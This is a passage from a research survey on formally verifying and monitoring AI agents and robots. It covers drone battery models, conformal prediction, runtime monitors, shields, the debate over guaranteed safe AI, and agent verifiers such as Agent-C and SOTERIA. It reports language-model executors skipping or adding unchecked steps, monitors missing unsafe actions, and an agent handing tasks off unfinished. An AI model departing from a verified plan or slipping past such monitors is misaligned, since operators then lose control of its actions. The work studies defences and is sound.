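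A 10% error rate has serious consequences for a large fleet. Suppose that 2% of the 24,000 plans in the earlier example are unsafe, and that RepV has the same error rate for safe and unsafe plans. In every shift, it would accept 48 of the 480 unsafe plans and reject about 2,350 safe ones. A sound checker with the right rules and domain model would accept none of the unsafe plans.

Yang and colleagues use 400 further examples to calculate the probability that accompanies each verdict, and the calculation assumes that new plans resemble those examples. They argue that the network mostly learns how the language model reasons, which changes little from one robot to another. But they also use the probabilities to retrain the planner, which changes the plans that RepV has to judge, so the team would have to repeat the calibration with fresh, formally checked plans. Their use of "safe" can also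 mislead, because they apply it to any plan on which the language model and the model checker agree, even if both find that the plan breaks the rule.

RepV saves the work of writing a formula for each new rule, so it is useful for ranking draft plans or for screening them against rules that nobody has formalised yet. It is slower than the model checker, taking an average of 2.5 seconds per plan compared with less than 0.1. For a rule that already has a formula, the final decision should be based on the model checker's result, because the model checker is both faster and sound.

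## Making the formal model match the physical world

The checker accepted the repaired drone plan because the domain model assumes that each flight uses a fixed amount of battery charge. Wind, cold and an ageing battery change the actual amount, and the proof accounts for none of them. Engineers can extend the model to cover the conditions the drone will meet, and they can take measurements during the flight to check that conditions stay within what the model covers.

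### How a headwind defeats a correct proof

On the first trip of the repaired plan, the drone flies from base to P1, on to P2 and back to base. The flights use 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 units and the two inspections use 10, so the drone should land with 35. If a headwind makes every flight use 30% more, the flights use 71.5 units and the drone lands with 18.5, which is below the required reserve of 20. The checker's result is still correct, because the plan keeps the reserve in the model, but the model is wrong about that day's weather.

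The plan's margin follows from the same figures. If flight costs rise by a fraction h, the first landing keeps the reserve as long as

100 − 10 − 55(1 + h) ≥ 20, so h ≤ 15/55 ≈ 0.27

The second trip, to P3 and back, uses 50 units for flights and 5 for the inspection, so it can tolerate a 50% rise in flight consumption. The whole plan therefore keeps the reserve as long as that rise is no more than about 27%.

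The first trip has 15 units to spare. The aged battery imagined earlier uses up seven of them, because the flight from P1 to P2 then takes 22 units instead of 15. The flights now total 62 units, and a further rise of 13% breaks the rule. A team that tests the old battery only in calm air and the headwind only with a new battery could miss this combination.

Raising the estimate for every flight by the same percentage is a simplification, because a wind that slows the drone on the way out often helps it on the way back. Here, this makes the estimates too high, which is the safer error.

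### Checking a range of conditions

The model can give each flight a range of energy use instead of a single value. An SMT solver then searches the range for a value that breaks the rule. If h ranges from 0 to 25%, the solver finds none, because the drone lands with at least 21.25 units. If the range extends to 30%, the solver can return h = 30% as a counterexample.

For this plan, testing the strongest headwind would have been enough, since more wind always leaves less charge. That shortcut can fail when a plan branches. In the earlier branching plan, the drone flies directly to P2, inspects it and continues to P3 only if it has at least 65 units left. With a full battery at take-off, the results are:

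| Rise in flight costs | Charge after inspecting P2 | Next step | Charge at landing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 75 | Continue to P3 | 30 |
| 30% | 69 | Continue to P3 | 12 |
| 60% | 63 | Fly home | 31 |

The plan is safe in calm air and in a strong wind but not in between, because a moderate wind leaves the drone with just enough charge to make the wrong decision. It fails for rises between about 17% and 50%, so someone who tested only the two extremes would have approved it. A solver that treats h as an unknown number finds the failure, and raising the threshold from 65 to 72 fixes it if the wind affects all flights equally.

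The drone-mission check by Ul Ain and colleagues, described earlier, treats the drone's surroundings as unknowns, like h above. Their model also tracks the drone's position and battery at each step, and includes a failure state for when the drone can no longer recover safely. They don't list wind as an unknown, but an engineer could account for it by treating the battery used in flight as an unknown with a range of values.

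The engineer still has to choose how wide the range should be. A wider range covers more days but rules out more plans:

| Largest rise in flight costs that the model allows | Plan with the fewest trips that keeps the reserve |
| --- | --- |
| 27% | Two trips: P1 and P2, then P3 |
| 50% | Three trips, one to each pylon |
| More than 50% | None, because the drone cannot reach P3 and return |

A model that includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is a sound over-approximation. Any rule that holds in such a model also holds in reality. But if the model allows too much, the checker rejects every plan, which is safe but useless. The operator can sometimes avoid this by limiting the real conditions so that a narrower model still covers them, for example by keeping a drone on the ground when the wind exceeds a limit.

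### Facts that come from a neural network

Suppose a robot at a waterworks is allowed to start a pump only while a certain valve is closed. The proof of its plan uses the fact "the valve is closed", which a neural network supplies from a camera image. The network outputs a probability, say 95%, which other software converts to "true". A safety margin may cover an error in a numeric value such as a flight cost, but not a valve wrongly reported as closed.

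In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, a vision-language model proposes facts about a household robot's surroundings, such as "the apple is in the fridge". Ordinary software accepts a proposed location only if several viewpoints support it or the robot has confirmed it by interacting with the object, for instance by briefly picking it up. A language model then plans from the accepted facts and can choose only actions whose preconditions hold.

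In two simulated household environments, agents built on open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of tasks. The smallest agent beat a 27-billion-parameter model that chose actions directly from images, by 32 percentage points in one environment and 63 in the other. Most of the agents' failures came from perception, not planning.

These agents make one best guess about the home and plan as if it were certain. A more cautious system would keep every plausible guess and require the plan to be safe under all of them.

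### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a network's probabilities into a set of possible answers with a chosen error rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. A simple version works as follows:

1. Engineers collect n labelled photographs that the network did not train on.
2. They give each photograph a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
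3. They choose an error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, the software scores each possible answer in the same way and keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 photographs and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If that score is 0.92, the software keeps every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 8%. If the network gives 95% to "closed" and 5% to "open", the set contains only "closed", and the planner can use that fact. If it gives 88% and 12%, the set contains both answers, and the robot has to look again or follow a plan that is safe either way.

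This works because a new photograph from the same source as the 999 old ones is equally likely to score at any place in the ranking of all 1,000. Its score therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This argument does not depend on the quality of the network, so a poor network still meets the error rate, but it gives both answers so often that the result is of little use.

The statistical guarantee can be combined with a proof. If a plan is proved safe in every state the set allows, it satisfies its specification with probability at least 99%, provided that the domain model is right. Each further fact from the camera adds risk, so with 20 facts at 1% each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of 0.05% for each fact, which takes at least 1,999 photographs per fact. An error rate of one in a million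 would take about a million photographs, so rare errors are as hard to rule out here as in real-world trials.

The 99% is also an average over all photographs, so software can reach it while failing in the dangerous cases. If the valve is open in 1% of photographs, software that always answers "closed" is right 99% of the time but misses every open valve. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold from photographs of open valves. The set then includes "open" for at least 99% of open valves. This requires at least 99 photographs of open valves, which may be hard to collect at a plant that rarely opens them.

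The planner relies on single answers, which can be wrong more often than the average error rate suggests. Suppose 80% of photographs receive both answers, a result that is never wrong. All the errors then fall on the other 20%, so an overall error limit of 1% would allow up to 5% of the single answers to be wrong.

The guarantee lapses when new photographs no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The plant might fit a different type of valve, water might collect on the lens, or the planner might send the robot to a corner that nobody photographed. A thousand frames from one video are also less useful than a thousand separate photographs, because they show the same valve in the same light. The software gives no warning of a lapse, and its answers may look as certain as before. Some versions adjust the threshold after each mistake, which controls the error rate over the long run.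 However, someone has to find out the right answer afterwards, and controlling the long-run rate is not enough when a single mistake could flood a building.

### Hazards that the formal description leaves out

Correct perception doesn't help if the formal description has no rule about a hazard. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* introduces VIRF, a system for household robots that takes its safety knowledge from real-world documents. A language model writes a plan, and a logic program checks it against a formal safety ontology, a structured description of objects, their properties and the dangers they create. If the plan is unsafe, the program reports the cause so that the language model can repair the plan instead of just dropping the unsafe step.

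On a set of difficult home safety tasks, VIRF's plans contained no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions, the highest share among the systems compared. The language model needed an average of 1.1 rounds of correction. But the hazard count covers only hazards that the researchers had described. Building the knowledge base from documents exposed significant gaps in existing benchmarks, which suggests that hand-written lists of household dangers are often incomplete. The new list may be incomplete too, and a plan whose only hazards were unlisted would count as safe.

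Some rules need more physical detail than a plan contains. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2026) gives two rules for a robot that cooks. The oven must eventually be off again after the robot turns it on, and no paper towel may be near the oven while it is on. A checker can confirm the first rule from the plan's list of steps, but not the second, because the list doesn't contain distances.

SENTINEL therefore tests a robot's language model at three levels:

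- **Meaning.** The language model translates safety rules from prose into temporal logic, and a program tests whether each formula is equivalent to a reference formula.
- **Plan.** A checker compares the high-level plan with the rules that need no physical detail.
- **Movement.** A simulator carries out the plan several times. The software merges the runs into a tree of possible futures and checks every branch, including distances and timing if the simulator represents them.

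SENTINEL shows where a failure begins. A robot may misunderstand the rule about the paper towel, understand it but plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly. The check at the level of movement is formal, but it covers only the runs in the tree. If the towel slides off the counter in one run out of a thousand, the tree will probably not include that run. SENTINEL is a way to evaluate robots before use, but it doesn't prove that a particular kitchen is safe.

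### Measurements that keep a proof valid

Allowing for a wide range of flight costs still assumes that the real costs stay within that range. ModelPlex, a method for hybrid systems, turns that assumption into a test that a computer can run during the flight. A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines a computer's separate decisions with continuous physical change, such as motion or a draining battery. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the observation that any model "necessarily deviates from the real world".

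The proof has the form A → [α]P, which means that if condition A holds at the start, the safety property P holds after every run of the model α. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how measurements connect this proof to the real world. The software measures the machine's state at two moments and tests whether some run of α leads from the earlier state to the later one. If so, the proof covers the later state, so that state satisfies P.

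For the drone, suppose the flight from P1 to P2 takes five minutes and normally uses 3 units of charge per minute. The proof allows for 25% more, so the model permits any rate r from 0 to 3.75. If the drone leaves P1 with charge c and has charge c⁺ after t minutes, the question is whether a permitted rate explains the change. Removing r from that question leaves a condition that contains only measurable quantities:

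c − 3.75t ≤ c⁺ ≤ c

Suppose the drone leaves P1 with 70 units. After two minutes, it should have at least 62.5. A reading of 64 satisfies the condition, so the proof still applies. A reading of 61 violates it, because the drone is using 4.5 units per minute, 50% more than normal. If it continued with the plan in that wind, it would land at base with 12.5 units, but it still has enough charge to turn back at once and land with more than 20.

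ModelPlex derives such conditions automatically and proves them correct. An engineer writing them by hand might forget a case or reverse an inequality. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes two kinds of monitor. The controller monitor tests a decision from unverified software, which could include a language model, and the model monitor tests whether the physical result fits the equations.

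Sensors also add errors. If each battery reading can be off by 1 unit in either direction, a measured drop of 7 units could be a real drop of 9, which is too much for two minutes. The condition must therefore allow a measured drop of at most 5.5 units instead of 7.5. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state. According to the paper, a monitor detects a physical deviation only once it has begun, so the machine also needs enough margin to recover.

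The program on the machine must also match the verified model. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses a chain of proofs in three proof tools to produce executable controllers and monitors, which were tested on ordinary commercial robots. The main remaining question is whether the physical model is accurate, and the monitors check this while the robot runs.

A monitor can compare only the quantities in the model. If a crane now stands beside P2 and the model has no cranes, the drone's charge may look normal until the collision. ModelPlex would also have done little at Thule unless the designers had included some quantity that the moon's reflection pushed outside its expected range.

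### The dispute over how much of the world can be modelled

Battery charge is a single number with well-understood physics. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend guarantees to much more complex settings, including some that involve people. Their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, with over-approximation where feasible. They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a neural simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. At level 5, the proof covers all possible worlds and needs no model.

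A single system can mix these levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose defining a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for each one. For a drone that flies near a footpath, the model could allow a walker to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof would then hold wherever the walker goes within that speed limit.

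Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, disputes the value of this approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The main objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent examining the threats directly. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that nobody could write the model such a proof needs, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

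Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on this approach, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, Ammann argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They could compare each of the virus's proteins with the proteins on the surface of a human cell to test whether any could help the virus enter. This test would be safe, though it would reject some useful gene therapies.

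The example shows how much depends on the specification. A DNA sequence could do harm without infecting anyone, for example by coding for a toxin, so a DNA machine would need further rules. Omohundro, a co-author of both papers, suggests a simpler solution in a comment on Ammann's reply. A board of biologists would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would need only a proof that it makes nothing else. This is a realistic task for formal verification because it doesn't require a model of biology. The proof would not cover the biologists' judgement about what is safe.

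Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful over-approximations are feasible. The drone example shows why this objection is serious, because no plan for all three pylons remains once the model allows flight costs to rise by more than 50%. Models of people are harder to keep narrow. One commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology in order to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users. Another suggests limiting how many bits of information the system may send to people, but admits that nobody knows a safe limit. A limit strict enough to prevent manipulation would also prevent most useful conversation.

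Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly accepts this, saying that the method suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is poorly suited to chatbots and the actions of individual people. Ammann still expects that securing many narrow systems, especially critical infrastructure, would reduce the damage that a hostile person or AI could do.

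Critics add that guarantees about the physical world will hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over, because the proof then needs to cover only the next few steps. The stricter reading of the drone's reserve rule works this way, since it requires that the drone be able at every moment to fly home and land with 20 units left.

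Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that accurate world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such a system would need an accurate understanding of the world. This argument seems weaker than the others. The AI's understanding might exist only in a neural network that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs just one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the checker might accept.

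### ARIA's programme and the evidence so far

Ammann's programme, which Dalrymple first directed, is the largest test of these ideas described here. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the original aim as combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build "gatekeeper" AI, which would identify and reduce the risks from other AI agents. The programme planned to demonstrate this in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or processes.

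It has since changed course twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped its planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, although existing cyber-physical projects could finish.

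Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the programme also changed because timely international agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to let many AI agents build and check formal models together, while people focus on the specifications and assumptions. It plans to move from software towards energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is due to end in late 2027.

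ARIA attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress and international politics, not to failed attempts to model the physical world, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But it postpones the evidence that would help most to settle the dispute. Cybersecurity is an easier test of world models, since a program's code already has an exact meaning. The best result that Ammann cites is also about software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can keep attackers out of a computer, but the attacks did not test whether a proof can cover the helicopter's flight.

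Evidence from physical systems is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues point to hand-written models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Bohrer and colleagues used robots to show that a proof about motion can carry over to real hardware. These cases involve a few measurable quantities and known equations. In one of ARIA's cyber-physical projects, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. The team is still working with companies to build and test AI systems based on those models.

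In another comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. A defender answered that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. That was reasonable then, but the paper is now two and a half years old. A convincing demonstration might be a controller that runs part of an electricity grid, publishes the limits its proof assumes, and records how often real measurements exceed them. If they rarely did, and the controller still saved money, the critics' main objection would be much weaker for systems of that kind.

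## Keeping execution within the verified plan

A checker approves a plan before the machine starts. Its guarantee holds only while the machine follows the plan and reaches the states the domain model predicts.

The executor may depart from the plan. This is unlikely when ordinary software carries out the steps, but many teams use a language model instead because it can respond to requests that the plan doesn't cover. That flexibility also lets it skip a step or take one that nobody checked.

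Events may also lead to a state that the plan doesn't cover, even if the executor follows every step. For example, the wind may rise, a road may close, or a payment system may stop responding halfway through a transaction. A runtime monitor has to detect either problem in time, and something has to determine what the machine does next.

### The drone in a headwind

Suppose the drone meets the earlier 30% headwind on the first trip of the repaired plan, to P1 and P2 and back. The flight to P1 uses 26 units instead of 20 and the inspection uses 5, so the drone is ready to leave P1 with 69 units instead of 75.

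The monitor reads 69 and has to predict whether the rest of the trip will keep the reserve of 20. Its answer depends on which flight costs it uses:

| Step | Charge predicted with the old costs | Charge predicted with costs 30% higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready to leave P1 | 69 | 69 |
| Fly to P2 | 54 | 49.5 |
| Inspect P2 | 49 | 44.5 |
| Fly to base | 29 | 18.5 |

A monitor that uses the old estimates of battery use predicts that the drone will land with 29 units and lets it continue. The drone lands with 18.5 and breaks the rule. The battery reading is correct, but the monitor treats the missing six units as a one-off loss, when they are a sign that the next flights will also use more than estimated.

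A better monitor divides the 26 units used by the 20 expected, multiplies the expected use for each remaining flight by the resulting 1.3, and predicts the 18.5. It sends the drone back from P1, and the drone lands with 43 units left.

The factor of 1.3 is only an estimate, because it comes from a single flight. If each battery reading can be off by one unit in either direction, the flight may have used anywhere from 24 to 28 units, and the true factor lies between 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.2, the drone could have finished the trip and landed with about 22 units left. A conservative monitor uses 1.4, so it sometimes aborts a trip that the drone could have completed safely.

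A ModelPlex monitor that allows 25% extra consumption would have raised an alarm on arrival at P1, because the flight used more than the 25 units allowed. The alarm doesn't determine what the drone should do next.

### Blocking, replacing and re-planning

Suppose the drone has flown on and reaches P2 with 49.5 units. If it skips the inspection, it can still land with 23.5.

The monitor could block the inspection and let the executor choose the next action. Blocking a software agent's action usually leaves things as they were, but a drone in the air uses charge while it waits for the next action, so blocking alone keeps it safe for only a short time.

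The monitor could instead replace the inspection with a flight home. That removes the immediate danger, but the old plan is now useless because its later steps depend on the drone having inspected P2.

Once the drone is back at base, a planner can write a new plan from the measured state and the updated energy requirements, and the checker can verify it. With flights using 30% more energy, one plan that passes is to recharge, inspect P2 and return, then recharge, inspect P3 and return. The drone lands with 43 units left the first time and 30 the second. Of the three responses, only this one completes the mission with a guarantee, but it takes the longest.

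### Shields

A monitor that tests only the next action can let a machine reach a state where it has no safe action left. The filter described earlier allowed each flight to P1, P2 and P3, after which no flight home would keep the reserve. A shield avoids this by allowing only actions from which safety can still be maintained, whatever the surroundings do within stated limits.

Software computes a shield by treating the machine and its surroundings as opponents in a game:

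1. Start with every state that breaks no safety rule.
2. Remove a state if, for every action the machine could take there, the surroundings have some response that leads outside the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The machine can stay safe indefinitely from any state that remains. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay in this set. In calm air, the drone must have at least 40 units at P1 or P2 and 45 at P3 to be in the set, which is the stricter reading of the reserve rule. The drone would have reached P3 with 40 units, so the shield blocks that flight.

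*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on shields for programs that learn by trial and error, requires a shield to be correct and to interfere as rarely as possible. The shield can either remove unsafe options before the program chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) computes the most permissive shield for systems with continuous quantities by dividing their states into a finite grid. Some shields accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of each action from a probabilistic model and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%.

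A shield does not check whether the drone can still reach its goal, so it can keep the drone safe and still let it waste a flight. If the shield allows for flights that use up to 30% more energy than planned, the drone needs at least 46 units at P1 or P2. At P1 it has 69 and would reach P2 with 49.5, so the shield permits the flight. The shield then blocks the inspection at P2 because it would leave only 44.5, which means the drone flew there for nothing. The monitor that checked the rest of the plan turned the drone back one flight earlier.

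### A shield for a walking robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez's *SafeTap* puts a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. A person gives a command such as "trot slowly and turn left", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning direction and posture. A second code describes the surroundings, including terrain, slope, wind and battery level.

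The rules are written in temporal logic. For instance, the robot's speed level must not exceed 3 on slippery ground (the maximum is 15), and the robot must not gallop on a steep slope. Software computes the shield before the robot starts. As the robot walks, the shield allows each action that follows the rules and replaces any other with a permitted one. The shield also has memory, so it can enforce rules such as a forced stop after several slips in a row.

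Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot in 120 runs each, with 1,000 control steps per run. The robot never broke the rules with the shield, but without it broke them 495 times under human commands and 560 times when a language model also did the planning. The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

The shield slowed the robots. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the average speed fell from 11.0 to 7.1. When the planning model received an explanation of each correction, it repeated unsafe proposals about 59% less often. It still made some unsafe proposals, so the shield remained necessary.

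The same software could have produced a complete controller, which would need no language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez chose not to do this because no small model accurately captures terrain, contact with the ground and sensor errors. A controller built on one would be too cautious or would rest on a drastic simplification. A shield needs a much smaller model, covering only what its rules mention.

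These results show zero breaches of the rules that the shield enforces, in a simulator whose slopes change no faster than the shield assumes. They don't show that level 3 is slow enough to prevent a fall on real ice. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work as a first step and are now preparing tests on a physical robot.

### What blocking costs

An agent that refuses every request breaks no rules, so counting violations is not enough to judge a monitor. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

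*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, in which a verifier examined each action before the agent carried it out. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they usually failed to find a permitted way to finish. The extra checking and planning also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed.

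A verifier that intercepts 94% of unsafe actions can still miss some during a task. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the verifier catches each independently with a probability of 94%, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

The result has other limitations. The 94% comes from one model in the shop tasks. The verifier was a language model, so it gave no formal guarantee. Both models in the study were small, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and their safe success rate was about as low without the verifier, so blocking neither helped them nor caused their failure. Dantas and colleagues consider the finding the most consequential in their survey but give it their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study.

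Blocking actions can even raise the success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases where the blocked action would have changed a record incorrectly and made the task impossible.

Giving the agent a reason for the block also helps. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues built a monitor for household robots that blocks an action, reports which rule it would break and prompts GPT-4 for a different action. With expert-checked formulas for the rules, the simulated robot broke no rules and completed 98% of its tasks. When GPT-4 received the rules only as text, it followed them in 54–62% of runs. The tasks were easy, since all were possible under the rules and each came with a worked example. In three further tests on a real robot, the task conflicted with the rules, and the monitor stopped the robot before it reached an unsafe state.

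### Agent-C: generating a permitted action

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which looks for a permitted action while the language model is still writing. It resembles the filter for PlanGPT described earlier, but it enforces rules about the whole history of a conversation, such as "identify the customer before looking up an order". It works as follows:

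1. The language model writes a tool call, which is a request to a program such as the order database.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier calls. An SMT solver tests whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules.
3. If one could, the call goes ahead.
4. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes another. With open-weight models, the software can go back to the start of the call and make the same words less likely. With commercial models, it has to request a whole new answer.
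5. After a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call from this procedure keeps the record within the rules. They don't prove that the procedure will find a useful call, so an agent can remain safe without making progress on its task.

They tested Agent-C on the same kinds of airline and shop tasks. No run broke a rule, and the safe success rate rose for every model:

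| Model | Shop, without Agent-C | Shop, with Agent-C | Airline, without Agent-C | Airline, with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The small models gained the most, probably because they broke the rules most often on their own. With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

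Step 2 makes Agent-C more permissive than a shield. Suppose a rule requires an agent that opens a valve to close it later. The solver allows the agent to open the valve because a later call to close it would satisfy the rule, but it doesn't model whether the valve might jam. A shield would treat a jam as possible and forbid opening the valve unless there was another way to stay safe. This difference matters little for rules about what must happen before an action, since the record already shows whether it happened.

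### SOTERIA: a verified plan with a monitor

He and colleagues argue that an agent recovers better from a block if it already has a verified plan to return to. SOTERIA, which rejected the faulty airline plan described earlier, checks an agent's plan before the first tool call, then monitors every call.

The language model writes the plan as a guarded transition system, a diagram whose states are stages of the work and whose arrows are steps from one stage to the next. A step can call a tool, and it may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far. In the airline plan, for example, a guard allows the cancellation step only if the booking is at most 24 hours old.

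Common procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund, become sub-plans that SOTERIA verifies separately and reuses. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed the check within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

#### Three properties before execution

SOTERIA turns three properties into verification conditions and passes them to Dafny:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition. A refund tool, for instance, may require a positive amount.
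- The plan can't get stuck. Each stage must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold there. If the guards were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no next step, and SOTERIA would reject the plan.
- Every possible run satisfies the policy. For this, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of each call's order, inputs and result, and of where each value came from. The rule about flown trips, for example, then becomes a condition on the entries in this log.

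If a check fails, the language model receives the reason and can try again up to eight times. If no attempt passes every check, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the rest. The agent may therefore follow a plan that lacks a complete proof, even though the paper's title refers to "formally verified planning".

#### The monitor during execution

Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the real log and blocks the call if the extended log would break a rule. After the call, it compares the result with what the tool is supposed to guarantee. If the result doesn't match, SOTERIA stops, because the proof relied on a false description of the tool.

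Blocking an action can't enforce a rule that requires something to happen later, such as reading a file back after writing it. Checking the plan in advance covers such rules, and the monitor checks for any required steps that remain undone when the task ends.

The executor receives the remaining plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. In the normal mode, it may also call tools outside the plan, for example when a customer who is cancelling one booking asks about another. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan and accepts only fully verified plans. It suits work where no departure is acceptable, but it would stop the executor from handling the customer's harmless question.

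#### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 longer tasks with files, documents and computer commands. They compared it with an agent without safeguards and with three other kinds of monitor. Each cell shows SOTERIA's safe success rate, followed by the best rate among the alternatives:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Longer tasks |
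| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60%, 50% | 35%, 20% | 12%, 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62%, 36% | 46%, 39% | 16%, 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70%, 30% | 56%, 32% | 9%, 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88%, 56% | 90%, 47% | 19%, 12% |

Conformance, the share of tasks without any violation, was 100% in all twelve combinations, while no alternative exceeded 93%. He and colleagues measured conformance with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor works. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company that formalizes a new policy will start without such corrections.

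The monitor accounts for most of the gain in conformance. He and colleagues added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks. Static verification, which checks the plan before execution, raised conformance only from 74% to 80% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% with Gemini 3 Flash. Sub-plans brought Gemini to 58% and left GPT unchanged. The monitor then raised both to 100%. This pattern is to be expected when the executor is free to depart from the plan.

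The plan seems to help mainly by getting the agent to finish the task. In the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With a plan that specified the next step, it made the change every time.

The benefit is less certain for smaller models. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts. SOTERIA averaged 50.8%, and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, averaged 48.0%. This difference could be due to chance, although AgentSpec still let some violations through.

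On the longer tasks, SOTERIA's success rate was only between 9% and 19%. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of them, but only 12% without a violation. SOTERIA raised the safe share to 19% but lowered the total completed, so even a monitor with a verified plan can leave more tasks unfinished.

These results make the finding by Sah and colleagues look less general, since they show that strict enforcement can coexist with a useful safe success rate. It is harder to tell why, because SOTERIA combined stronger models, formal rules and a plan to return to. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Agent-C reached about 40% with an 8-billion-parameter model. But each study used its own definition of a violation, and a team that scores runs with the same rules its monitor enforces will get a better result than one that audits them separately.

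### What verified re-planning still lacks

When a call is blocked and the plan contains no alternative, SOTERIA's executor falls back on its own reasoning, with the monitor still in place. The next step would be to stop, write a new plan from the current state and verify it before continuing.

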